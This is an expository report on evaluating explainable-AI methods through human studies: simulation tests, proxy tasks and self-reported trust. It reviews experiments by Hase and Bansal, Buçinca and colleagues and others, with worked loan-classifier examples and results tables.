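# Simulatability, Proxy Tasks and Self-Reports as Measures of Explanation Quality

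## How explanations came to be judged by what people can predict

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. Researchers have built many explanation methods and need a way to tell the good ones from the bad. In studies with human participants, they ask people to predict what the model will do, ask how much people trust or like an explanation, or count how often people decide correctly with the model's help. These measures often disagree, and much of the research since 2018 concerns which of them to rely on.

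Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its past loans. The classifier takes each new applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and a few other facts, and outputs "approve" or "reject". It is the task model, which means the model whose outputs somebody wants explained. The classifier rejects one applicant, and an explanation method attaches a short list: debt counted heavily towards rejection, and income slightly towards approval. A loan officer reads the list.

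In a simulation test, a researcher could hide the classifier's outputs on the next twenty applications and ask the officer to predict them. For a self-report measure, the researcher could ask the officer to rate the list from 1 to 5 for clarity or trust. In a decision task, the officer could get the applications with the classifier's recommendations and lists attached, make the real decisions, and wait to see who repays. The results can disagree. The officer might learn from the lists that the classifier rejects nearly everyone with large debts, predict its outputs almost perfectly, dislike the lists for being crude, and still approve bad loans because debt isn't what stops this bank's customers from repaying.

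### What the officer might see

The list of income and debt is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the predominant paradigm of the field. They distinguish global attributions, which give each feature one score for the whole model, from local ones, which give it a separate score for each input. LIME, a widely used local method from 2016, makes many altered copies of an application, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights become the scores. SHAP, another common method, divides the output among the features using a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For photographs, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels.

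A rule-based explanation would instead give the officer a condition, such as "debt above 15,000 and income below 35,000: reject". Anchor searches for rules that hold with high probability, so that nearly any application meeting the condition would get the same output. An example-based explanation would show past applications that the classifier treats as similar to this one, much as a doctor might justify a diagnosis by citing earlier cases. Feature attributions were also the most frequent kind of explanation in the 97 papers with human participants surveyed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022).

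Any of these explanations can be convincing without being accurate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the task model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on the distinction because so many papers conflated the two. One of their examples is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. It learns to produce reasons that sound good, but its training doesn't guarantee any connection between those reasons and the computation behind the decision. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that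 situation.

People's judgements of whether an explanation looks right measure its plausibility and cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not have needed the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

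A feature-importance score can be faithful, in that it correctly shows that the model uses a feature, and still leave people unable to predict what the model will do. Haufe and colleagues construct a model with two inputs, where $x_1 = y - x_2$ and $x_2$ has no statistical relation to the target $y$. The best linear model adds the inputs, since $x_1 + x_2 = y$. Both weights are 1, so LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods assign importance to $x_2$. The model does need $x_2$ to cancel the noise in $x_1$, but its output is statistically independent of $x_2$. A reader who has the whole formula can predict every output, but one who knows only that $x_2$ is "important", and expects high values of it to go with high outputs, will predict no better than before. The same thing can happen with age and blood pressure, if blood pressure signals a disease and age only shifts the normal blood pressure.

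### From stepping through a model to predicting it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model learns to optimise and what people want from it. For example, a hiring algorithm should account for ethics and the law as well as productivity, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the formula that training optimises. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model without necessarily showing how it works.

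Simulatability, one of Lipton's three senses of transparency, applies to the entire model, while decomposability applies to its individual parts and algorithmic transparency to the procedure that trains it. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A loan officer with a pencil could do this for a classifier that adds up three weighted numbers but not for one that adds up three thousand, though the mathematics is no harder. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. He also distinguished the size of the whole model from the amount of calculation needed for one output, since a decision tree can have far too many branches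 to take in at once even when each path through it is short.

This definition treats simulatability as a property of the model, assumes the person has all of its parameters, and does not involve explanations. Later researchers kept the term but used it to measure different things. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes it as a measurable proxy for Lipton's idea, based on whether a person can reproduce the output within a reasonable error and time. There was no fixed protocol. One earlier study had measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while the 2020 paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help a person or program predict the task model's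 outputs. The predictor no longer has to perform any of the model's calculations, so researchers can run the test on neural networks that no one could work through by hand.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed making prediction a standard test. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and objected that existing evaluations largely relied on people recognizing interpretability when they saw it. They sorted possible evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

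In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real job with the system's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a comparison with explanations written by humans. They regarded good results as strong evidence because the experiment directly tests the system on its intended task, but finding and paying the experts is hard. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so that more people can take part, without expertise and for less money. In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a score without human participants, such as the number of features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being scored.

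Their examples of human-grounded evaluation include a preference test, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one, and two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a desired output. For the rejected loan applicant, the person would have to say what change in the application would turn the rejection into an approval.

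Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the counterfactual task in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Asking participants to invent edits does not scale well, so Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked participants to predict the model's output. For example, participants would be told that the applicant now owes half as much and asked whether the classifier approves or rejects the application. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines the task this way, and this report uses "counterfactual simulation" in that sense below.

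Forward simulation as first proposed had a flaw of its own, which Hase and Bansal pointed out. LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation of the very case in question can often just read off the answer. This is label leakage: the explanation gives away the output without conveying how the model works. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others, one of several controls that a fair test requires. Another was a baseline without explanations, which makes it possible to calculate a simulatability gain:

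$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

If officers correctly predict 70 of 100 classifier outputs after seeing plain examples, and 78 after seeing the same examples with explanations, the gain is 8 percentage points. The score of 78 alone is a poor measure of how much the explanations helped, because officers scored 70 without them.

"Proxy" has two meanings in this literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluation without humans, in which a computed quantity such as sparsity stands in for explanation quality. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) use "proxy task" for a task that people do, predicting the AI's decision, and contrast it with the "actual task" of deciding with the AI's help. They place their proxy task close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded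 category, so the word now refers to two different categories of the 2017 taxonomy. Rong and colleagues also use "proxy tasks" to mean tests of people's understanding. This report follows the later usage, in which a proxy task is a simplified task for people, usually simulation, that replaces the decision the system is meant to support. Scores that involve no participants are called computed scores.

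### Why researchers turned to users

Few people were running any of these tests in 2017. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) observed that most work in the field relied on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) warned that researchers were building explanations for themselves, and called for evaluation that focused more on people than on technology. It reviewed 23 papers from that year's main workshop on the subject, none of which contained an empirical test, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025).

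Research funding and law also contributed to this change. The American defence research agency DARPA ran an explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. Its teams were to assess whether their explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation started a long argument over whether people have a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, and the papers in Rong and colleagues' survey often mention it. Experiments with users followed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on image heatmaps, found 68 such studies in publications from 2016 to 2024, most from after 2020.

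Most XAI papers still included no user study, but the exact share that did is unclear. Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 XAI papers and could confirm a human evaluation in only 128, or 0.7 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because their search looked in titles and abstracts for words like "user" or "human" shortly before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but did not include "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. They note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 per cent. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that a third offered only anecdotal evidence. Suh and colleagues cite it for the estimate that one paper in five tested with users.

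### The case for simulation, and what it assumes

Researchers who did bring in participants had good reasons to ask for predictions. Someone who knows what drives a model should be able to predict its outputs, and Hase and Bansal take success at this as a sign that a person understands why the model produces them. The score is objective because researchers can run the model to get the right answer. They do not need to know whether the loan classifier is right about an applicant, so they do not have to wait years for repayments. Participants do not need to be experts, and the same test works for a list of weights, a rule or a set of similar cases, so researchers can compare explanation methods that have nothing else in common.

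There is less agreement about what a good score shows. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss forward simulation as one way to test faithfulness, on the reasoning that an explanation has captured something of the model if people who see only the input and the explanation arrive at the model's output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also notes a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model, but it uses simulatability to measure usefulness. Poché and colleagues explicitly contrast usefulness with faithfulness and associate simulatability with usefulness. Read cautiously, a gain shows that the explanations carried some information about the model's outputs on the cases tested. Any stronger conclusion depends on two assumptions.

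The first assumption is that people cannot predict a model without understanding it. Jacovi and Goldberg find a more general version in much of the research on faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This could fail. Suppose the loan classifier actually decides by postcode, and people with large debts happen to live in certain postcodes. An officer who believes that it decides by debt will predict it well until somebody from one of those postcodes applies without debts. Forward simulation on ordinary applications may never expose the mistake, but counterfactual simulation can if the researcher changes the debt and keeps the postcode the same.

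People can also predict a model's outputs by ignoring the model and doing its task themselves. If a classifier is usually right, anyone who knows the right answers can predict most of its outputs. Balancing the test between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong removes much of this advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Poché and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets balanced in this way, so that always giving the correct answer would score 50 per cent on average. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the classifiers' behaviour, the language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To score that high, they must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40 per cent of the cases it got wrong.

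A person can also understand a model without being able to predict its output. They may know exactly which features a large model uses and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and still be unable to add up a thousand effects. A low simulation score on a complex model may therefore reflect the difficulty of the arithmetic more than the quality of the explanation. Rong and colleagues, following Lipton, say that simulation is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough for people to grasp. They list easier questions that researchers have asked participants instead, such as which features the model uses, whether a higher value of one feature raises the prediction, and whether the model is wrong in a given case.

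The second assumption is that people who understand a model make better decisions with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated this as unproven, and listed as an open problem what a simplified task must preserve of the real one. They imagined a large table, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, from which researchers could learn which results carry over. They conceded that filling it would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

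There are reasons to doubt the link. A loan officer who can predict each rejection still has to work out which rejections are mistakes, and that requires knowledge of borrowers as well as of the classifier. Decisions can also improve when the explanations convey no understanding of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words and overrule it when it highlights punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

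A simulation test also makes participants study the AI and its explanations, because they have to predict what the AI will do. Someone making a decision with the AI's help can skip the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues expected many people to do so, citing evidence from cognitive science that people treat thinking as labour and avoid it where they can, even in medical diagnosis. They tested this by giving participants the same pictures of food under both kinds of task, and the results from predicting the AI did not carry over to deciding with its help.

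## Film reviews and incomes: do explanations help people predict a classifier?

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs, and designed their experiment to avoid mistakes they saw in earlier simulation tests. They used two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference to how well people predicted the networks.

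### What went wrong in earlier tests

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed people a text with its highest-scoring words highlighted and asked them to guess a classifier's output. The results correlated moderately with automatic measures based on deleting words. But the highlights explained the same output people were guessing, so the test was open to label leakage, since someone could guess "negative" just from seeing "dreadful" highlighted.

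In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowd workers saw 100 photographs paired with a single question, such as "Is it raining?". Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photographs, some workers were told after each guess what the model had done. On the remaining 50, workers who had received this feedback predicted the exact answer correctly 51 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who had not. Those given feedback had learned some of the model's habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" to the question about rain, whatever the photograph.

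Explanations had no statistically significant effect on either task. The researchers tried heatmaps of supposedly important regions, and charts of the model's confidence in its top five answers with the answers themselves hidden. In most conditions workers saw these for the same photographs they had to answer about, which should have made the task easier if anything. The researchers mention in a footnote that they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations when they piloted the task themselves.

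Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tested people on unseen inputs. They worried that people would apply an explanation where it does not hold. Someone who sees LIME give "not" a positive weight in "not bad" might expect it to count as positive in "not good". An Anchor rule has clearer limits because it applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions. They measured people's precision, the fraction of their confident predictions about the model that were correct. They reported that Anchor explanations led to higher precision with less effort than LIME or no explanations.

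Hase and Bansal objected that such a score favours very narrow explanations. Suppose a rule applies to 5 of 100 reviews, and a person answers only those and gets them all right. Her precision is 100 per cent. If she also had to answer the other 95 and tossed a coin for each, she would get about 52 or 53 of the 100 right.

### The four controls

Hase and Bansal combined four controls in one experiment:

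- They explained some inputs and tested people on different ones, to prevent label leakage.
- They measured how well people predicted the network from plain examples, without explanations, and used this as a baseline.
- They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.
- They made people answer every item.

Their claim that no earlier evaluation had included their kind of baseline isn't quite right. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had compared workers who got feedback and explanations with workers who got feedback alone, and had included a condition in which workers saw explanations only during training. But neither they nor Ribeiro and colleagues had balanced the test by whether the model was correct, which matters a lot.

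The film-review network was right about 81 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the network but reads reviews well could predict its output by judging for herself whether each review is positive or negative. On 100 ordinary reviews, she would match the network about 81 times.

In a balanced test, the network is wrong on 50 of the 100 reviews. The same person now scores 50, no better than tossing a coin. Somebody who has learned where the network goes wrong has 50 chances to show it instead of 19. Hase and Bansal also balanced the two kinds of error, so the network called half the reviews positive and half negative, and answering "positive" every time would also score 50. The balanced test is harder than ordinary use, where the network makes far fewer mistakes, so its scores do not measure how often people would ordinarily predict the network correctly.

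### The two tests

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the network's output but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

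The simulatability gain is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants also saw the examples and test items a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Repetition probably had little effect, since average accuracy hardly rose with several of the methods and fell with some.

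In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw each input with its true label and the network's output, then predicted the output on an edited version. In the second round, they repeated the task on the same items, this time with an explanation of the original output. A program made the edits by swapping a few words in each film review for similar words, or by changing one to three facts in a person's record. Half of the edits reversed the network's output, so always answering "no change" would score about 50 per cent.

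Each participant used one of five explanation methods. LIME listed five words or facts with their weights, along with a baseline score and the total. Anchor gave a rule. Prototype was itself a neural network, which classified each input by its closest match among a set of learned examples. Participants saw the closest match and up to six features that contributed most to the similarity. Decision Boundary looked for a small set of changes that would reverse the output and showed them one step at a time. Composite combined all four, because Hase and Bansal expected them to give complementary information.

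The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal trained them, tested them in person and screened them for understanding of the task. After excluding three people and testing ten again on a different dataset and method, they had 2,166 responses from 39 tests. These tests covered ten combinations of dataset and method, so some combinations had only three or four tests.

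### What the explanations changed

The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets, so each pair of columns covers the same responses.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
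| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

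Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.25 points (p = .014), with an interval from about 2 to 20. Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032), with an interval from about 1 to 18. Even these two results call for some caution, because the table contains twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect.

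The other eighteen results don't show that the explanations were useless. Composite explanations of film reviews, for example, could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 7 points to raising it by 15, and a 15-point gain would be very useful. The experiment was too small to rule out such a gain, or to show that the extra material in the Composite explanations made them less helpful, although LIME alone did much better than Composite on incomes.

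Prototype explanations seemed to help in counterfactual tests but not in forward ones. Hase and Bansal suggest that the prototypes may be useful only when people can see them next to the input. Forgetting may also partly explain the difference, since participants in the forward test could not look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

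### The bittersweet film

On one counterfactual item, no explanation method raised participants' accuracy above its first-round level. The network classified the original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants correctly predicted this change after seeing explanations.

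Anchor had produced a rule with a single condition, the word "bittersweet". The edit removed the word, so the rule no longer applied. According to the rule, "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive output, but it might not have been necessary.

LIME's list was misleading. It started from a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive", and none of its five words had a weight larger than 0.04 in either direction. The edit replaced three of those words. According to the weights, removing them would change the score by at most 0.12, so a careful reader would predict that the output stays positive. LIME also gave no weights to the new words, since they did not occur in the original.

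Decision Boundary showed another altered sentence that the network classified as negative, about "a sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Participants had to judge, with no help from the explanation, whether "teary" and "devoid" resembled "sappy" and "link" in whatever way affected the network's classification. Prototype's closest match was a sentence praising a first-time director, with no important words marked.

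LIME and Prototype did better on a review that began "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as positive and which were the words that mattered in this case. Before seeing explanations, 3 of 6 participants correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, and afterwards 5 of 6 did.

Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their edited sentences were unnatural, such as one that mentions "devoid events". They kept these sentences because the network produces an output for any input, and they wanted to test how well people understood all of its behaviour. This is reasonable for a test of understanding, but people might predict the network's output more accurately on edits that resemble real reviews.

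### Could participants tell which explanations helped?

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets. On the income data, however, LIME had the largest gain of the five methods and Composite the smallest.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to get the corresponding counterfactual item right. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct answer of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on incomes. Both intervals include zero, so they found no evidence that ratings predict correctness.

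Ratings and correctness may still be related. For film reviews, the interval includes both no change in correctness and a rise of 5 points for each step on the rating scale, and 640 responses were not enough to tell these apart. If the true change were 5 points, people who gave an explanation a 6 would be right roughly 20 points more often than people who gave it a 2, and ratings would be an easy-to-collect and quite informative measure. If it were zero, ratings would be worthless for this purpose. Hase and Bansal themselves say they have not shown that there is no association.

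The analysis also compares individual responses, not methods. It does not show whether the method with the highest average rating tends to help people most, and five methods would hardly be enough to find out.

### Why the same kind of explanation helps in one case and not another

LIME helped with incomes but made little difference with film reviews, and the experiment could not show why. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim found that people's ability to use an explanation may depend on the numbers they have to work with. They trained one neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes each. They explained each network with either a table of weights or a decision tree, each approximating the whole network.

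In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while predicting the networks' outputs. Some students who saw weights multiplied them by the attribute values and roughly added up the results. Others used only the weights' signs and whether each value looked high or low. Those who saw a tree followed its branches. The students also had to change one attribute to reverse the network's output, the original version of the counterfactual task, and some repeated a change they had made earlier.

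Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies and built them into CoXAM, a computer model of a person who predicts a classifier. For forward simulation, CoXAM gives each strategy $s$ a value:

$$V(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[T(s)]$$

Here $T(s)$ is the time the strategy takes, and $\gamma$ is how heavily the person weighs time. A quicker strategy can therefore be preferable to a slower one that is slightly more accurate. CoXAM also simulates forgetting, by making a weight or a branch of the tree easier to recall if it has been used often and recently.

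The main study had 340 online participants. When the explanation was visible, participants who saw trees predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7 per cent of the time, against 65.6 per cent for those who saw weights. For the wine network, once the explanation was hidden, participants who had learned weights scored 72.3 per cent and those who had learned trees scored 63.9 per cent. Trees were hard to remember, and hiding them lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

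CoXAM's average accuracy in forward simulation closely matched people's across 12 conditions, with a correlation of .91. But the researchers had fitted it to each participant's own answers, so this does not test how well it predicts new people. In the fitted simulations for wine, rough arithmetic with the weights was right 48 per cent of the time, while going by general impressions was right 73 per cent of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 63 per cent against 53. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the larger numbers in the wine data, which are harder to multiply and add in one's head, so an explanation can fail even when its weights are right.

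The study is weaker evidence on whether explanations help people predict a model at all, because it lacked several of Hase and Bansal's controls. Participants had to answer every item, and the networks gave each of the two outputs equally often. But the researchers did not balance the items by whether the network was correct, and when participants saw an explanation, it was for the same case they were predicting. The explanations agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the items, so anyone who followed the tree without error would score 90 per cent. The trials without an explanation in view were not a proper baseline either, because participants had seen explanations in other trials and could remember them. The drop in accuracy on those trials therefore measures how hard a tree is to remember, not a simulatability gain.

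### Large gains with a simulated rescue team

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, reported much larger gains than Hase and Bansal did. They explained the behaviour of two simulated agents, an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that rescues victims, in a disaster zone of 20 rooms. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate an agent, finds the path through the tree that leads to the agent's current action, and has a language model turn that path into a short explanation.

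In the user study, 29 participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted the same move again. According to the main text, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with the new method's explanations as with no explanation. The appendix gives 14.2 for this comparison and 4.0 for a different one. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80 per cent of the time if the ratio is 4.0, and 93 per cent if it is 14.2. The improvement is statistically significant in both the main text and the appendix.

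One of the sample explanations that the researchers gave the language model says that an engineer is moving east because there is rubble two rooms to the east. Anyone who reads this can guess that the engineer will move east again, even though the explanation concerns only the current move. The instructions also told participants to predict the next move "based on the explanation provided". A correct answer may therefore show that the explanation described the agent's plan accurately, without showing that the participant could predict the agent's behavior in a new situation.

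The study clearly meets only one of the four controls, the requirement to answer every item, because Zhang and colleagues told participants to guess if they were unsure. Participants first made a prediction without an explanation, which gives a baseline, but a second attempt at the same question might improve accuracy by itself. This probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because participants also got a second attempt with explanations that the language model had written from examples of the agent's behaviour instead of from the decision tree, and they did significantly worse with those.

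The study did not test explanations separately from the cases they explained, and it did not report any equivalent of balancing correct and incorrect outputs. An agent's move has no true label, but people can guess what a sensible rescuer would do, so a balanced test would include as many moves that differ from this guess as moves that fit it. The method also produced explanations only when the decision tree's prediction matched the agent's move, which left out cases where the tree had failed to imitate the agent.

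Showing that the large gain reflects knowledge of the agent would require a test in which participants read explanations of some situations and then predict the agent's behavior in others without explanations. Participants' preferences can't replace this test, because they predicted much better with the new method but did not significantly prefer it to the explanations written from examples. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

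## The nutrition experiments: predicting the AI compared with deciding with its help

Hase and Bansal tested only whether people could predict a classifier's output. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues compared predicting an AI with deciding with its help, in two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of food. In one experiment, participants predicted what an AI would conclude about each plate. In the other, they judged the plates themselves, with the AI's advice on most of them. People preferred different kinds of explanation in the two experiments, and the kind they preferred when deciding also left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

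### The plates and the two tasks

In every question, the AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, such as 30 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training one, so they could fix its accuracy at 75 per cent. It was right about 18 plates and wrong about 6, and the errors came at the same points in the sequence for every participant.

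Participants who were given explanations saw two kinds, each for 12 plates. One kind showed photographs of four other plates that the AI treated as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call these inductive, because the viewer has to work out a general pattern from particular cases. The other kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, which they call deductive because the viewer applies general facts about ingredients to the plate.

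Both kinds of explanation could expose the AI's errors. In one case, the list of ingredients showed that the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon. In another, the similar plates showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and answered "What will the AI decide?" The researchers gave them the fat content to test their understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of nutrition.

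In the decision task, 102 people had to judge for themselves whether each plate contained that much fat. Eighteen had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

### What people preferred and how well they did

The table compares the two kinds of explanation. Trust is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. For the decision task, Buçinca and colleagues report only a combined accuracy for all plates, so the two approximate values are calculated from their accuracies for plates the AI got right and plates it got wrong.

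| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 40% | 41% | **63%** | **48%** |
| Trust in the AI | **3.55** | **3.40** | **3.44** | **3.68** |
| Chose this AI as the more trustworthy | **58%** | **42%** | **35%** | **65%** |
| Preferred this AI | **62%** | **38%** | **37%** | **63%** |

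The differences in bold were statistically significant, though the preference in the decision task only just reached the usual threshold (p = .05).

People who had no help were right about 46 per cent of the plates, roughly what a coin toss would score. Those who saw only the AI's recommendations were right 68 per cent of the time, and those who also saw explanations 74 per cent. The explanations therefore helped, but copying the AI's answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. The improvement could mean that people caught more of the AI's errors or that they accepted more of its correct answers. The researchers did not report how often the group without explanations did each, so we cannot tell which.

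On the plates the AI got wrong, people gave the correct answer 63 per cent of the time with examples and 48 per cent with ingredients (p = .01). Because the question had only two possible answers, every wrong answer on these plates matched the AI's, so overreliance was 37 per cent with examples and 52 per cent with ingredients. Yet most people trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68 per cent said it was more helpful.

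Designers who chose explanations by popularity would have picked ingredients, which led people to accept more of the AI's errors. But examples are not necessarily better for every AI. When the AI was right, people were correct 81 per cent of the time with ingredients and 78 per cent with examples, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, ingredients would lead to more correct decisions overall with any AI that is wrong less than about one time in six.

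### Did the proxy task give the wrong answer?

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, which is direct evidence that results from a proxy task can fail to carry over. Buçinca and colleagues asked people in the proxy task which AI they would prefer if they had to evaluate the fat content of food, and 62 per cent chose the one with examples. Among people who actually did the evaluation, only 37 per cent preferred it. A team that ran only the proxy task would therefore have chosen the explanations that most users liked less.

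The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the gaps in average trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points. The researchers repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and got the same main results in terms of statistical significance, though they report this in a single sentence with no figures.

The replication doesn't show that the change of task caused the reversal, because the two experiments differed in other ways too. They used separate groups of online workers, who received $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision task. Only the people in the proxy task saw the true fat content.

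The wording of the explanations also differed. In the decision task, each explanation stated the AI's conclusion, for example that the listed ingredients did make up 30 per cent or more fat. The proxy task had to leave this out because it would have given away the answer. People might trust a list of ingredients more when it comes with a firm conclusion. Leaving out the conclusion might also make people think harder, whatever question they have to answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier work that gave decision-makers an explanation without a recommendation so that they had to reach the conclusion themselves. An experiment that used the same wording in both tasks and assigned people to them at random could separate these possibilities.

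The evidence that the two tasks give different results for performance is weaker. Over all 24 plates, neither task showed a significant difference between the two kinds of explanation. Their results differed only on the AI's errors, where the decision task showed a 15-point difference and the proxy task showed none. The proxy task was probably large enough to detect a difference of that size, because each of its 183 participants saw three errors with each kind of explanation, which gives 549 answers for each kind.

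More seriously, the proxy task was a poor test of what people understood. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right about 18 of the 24 plates. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI 75 per cent of the time. Participants averaged 64 per cent, so they would have scored higher that way.

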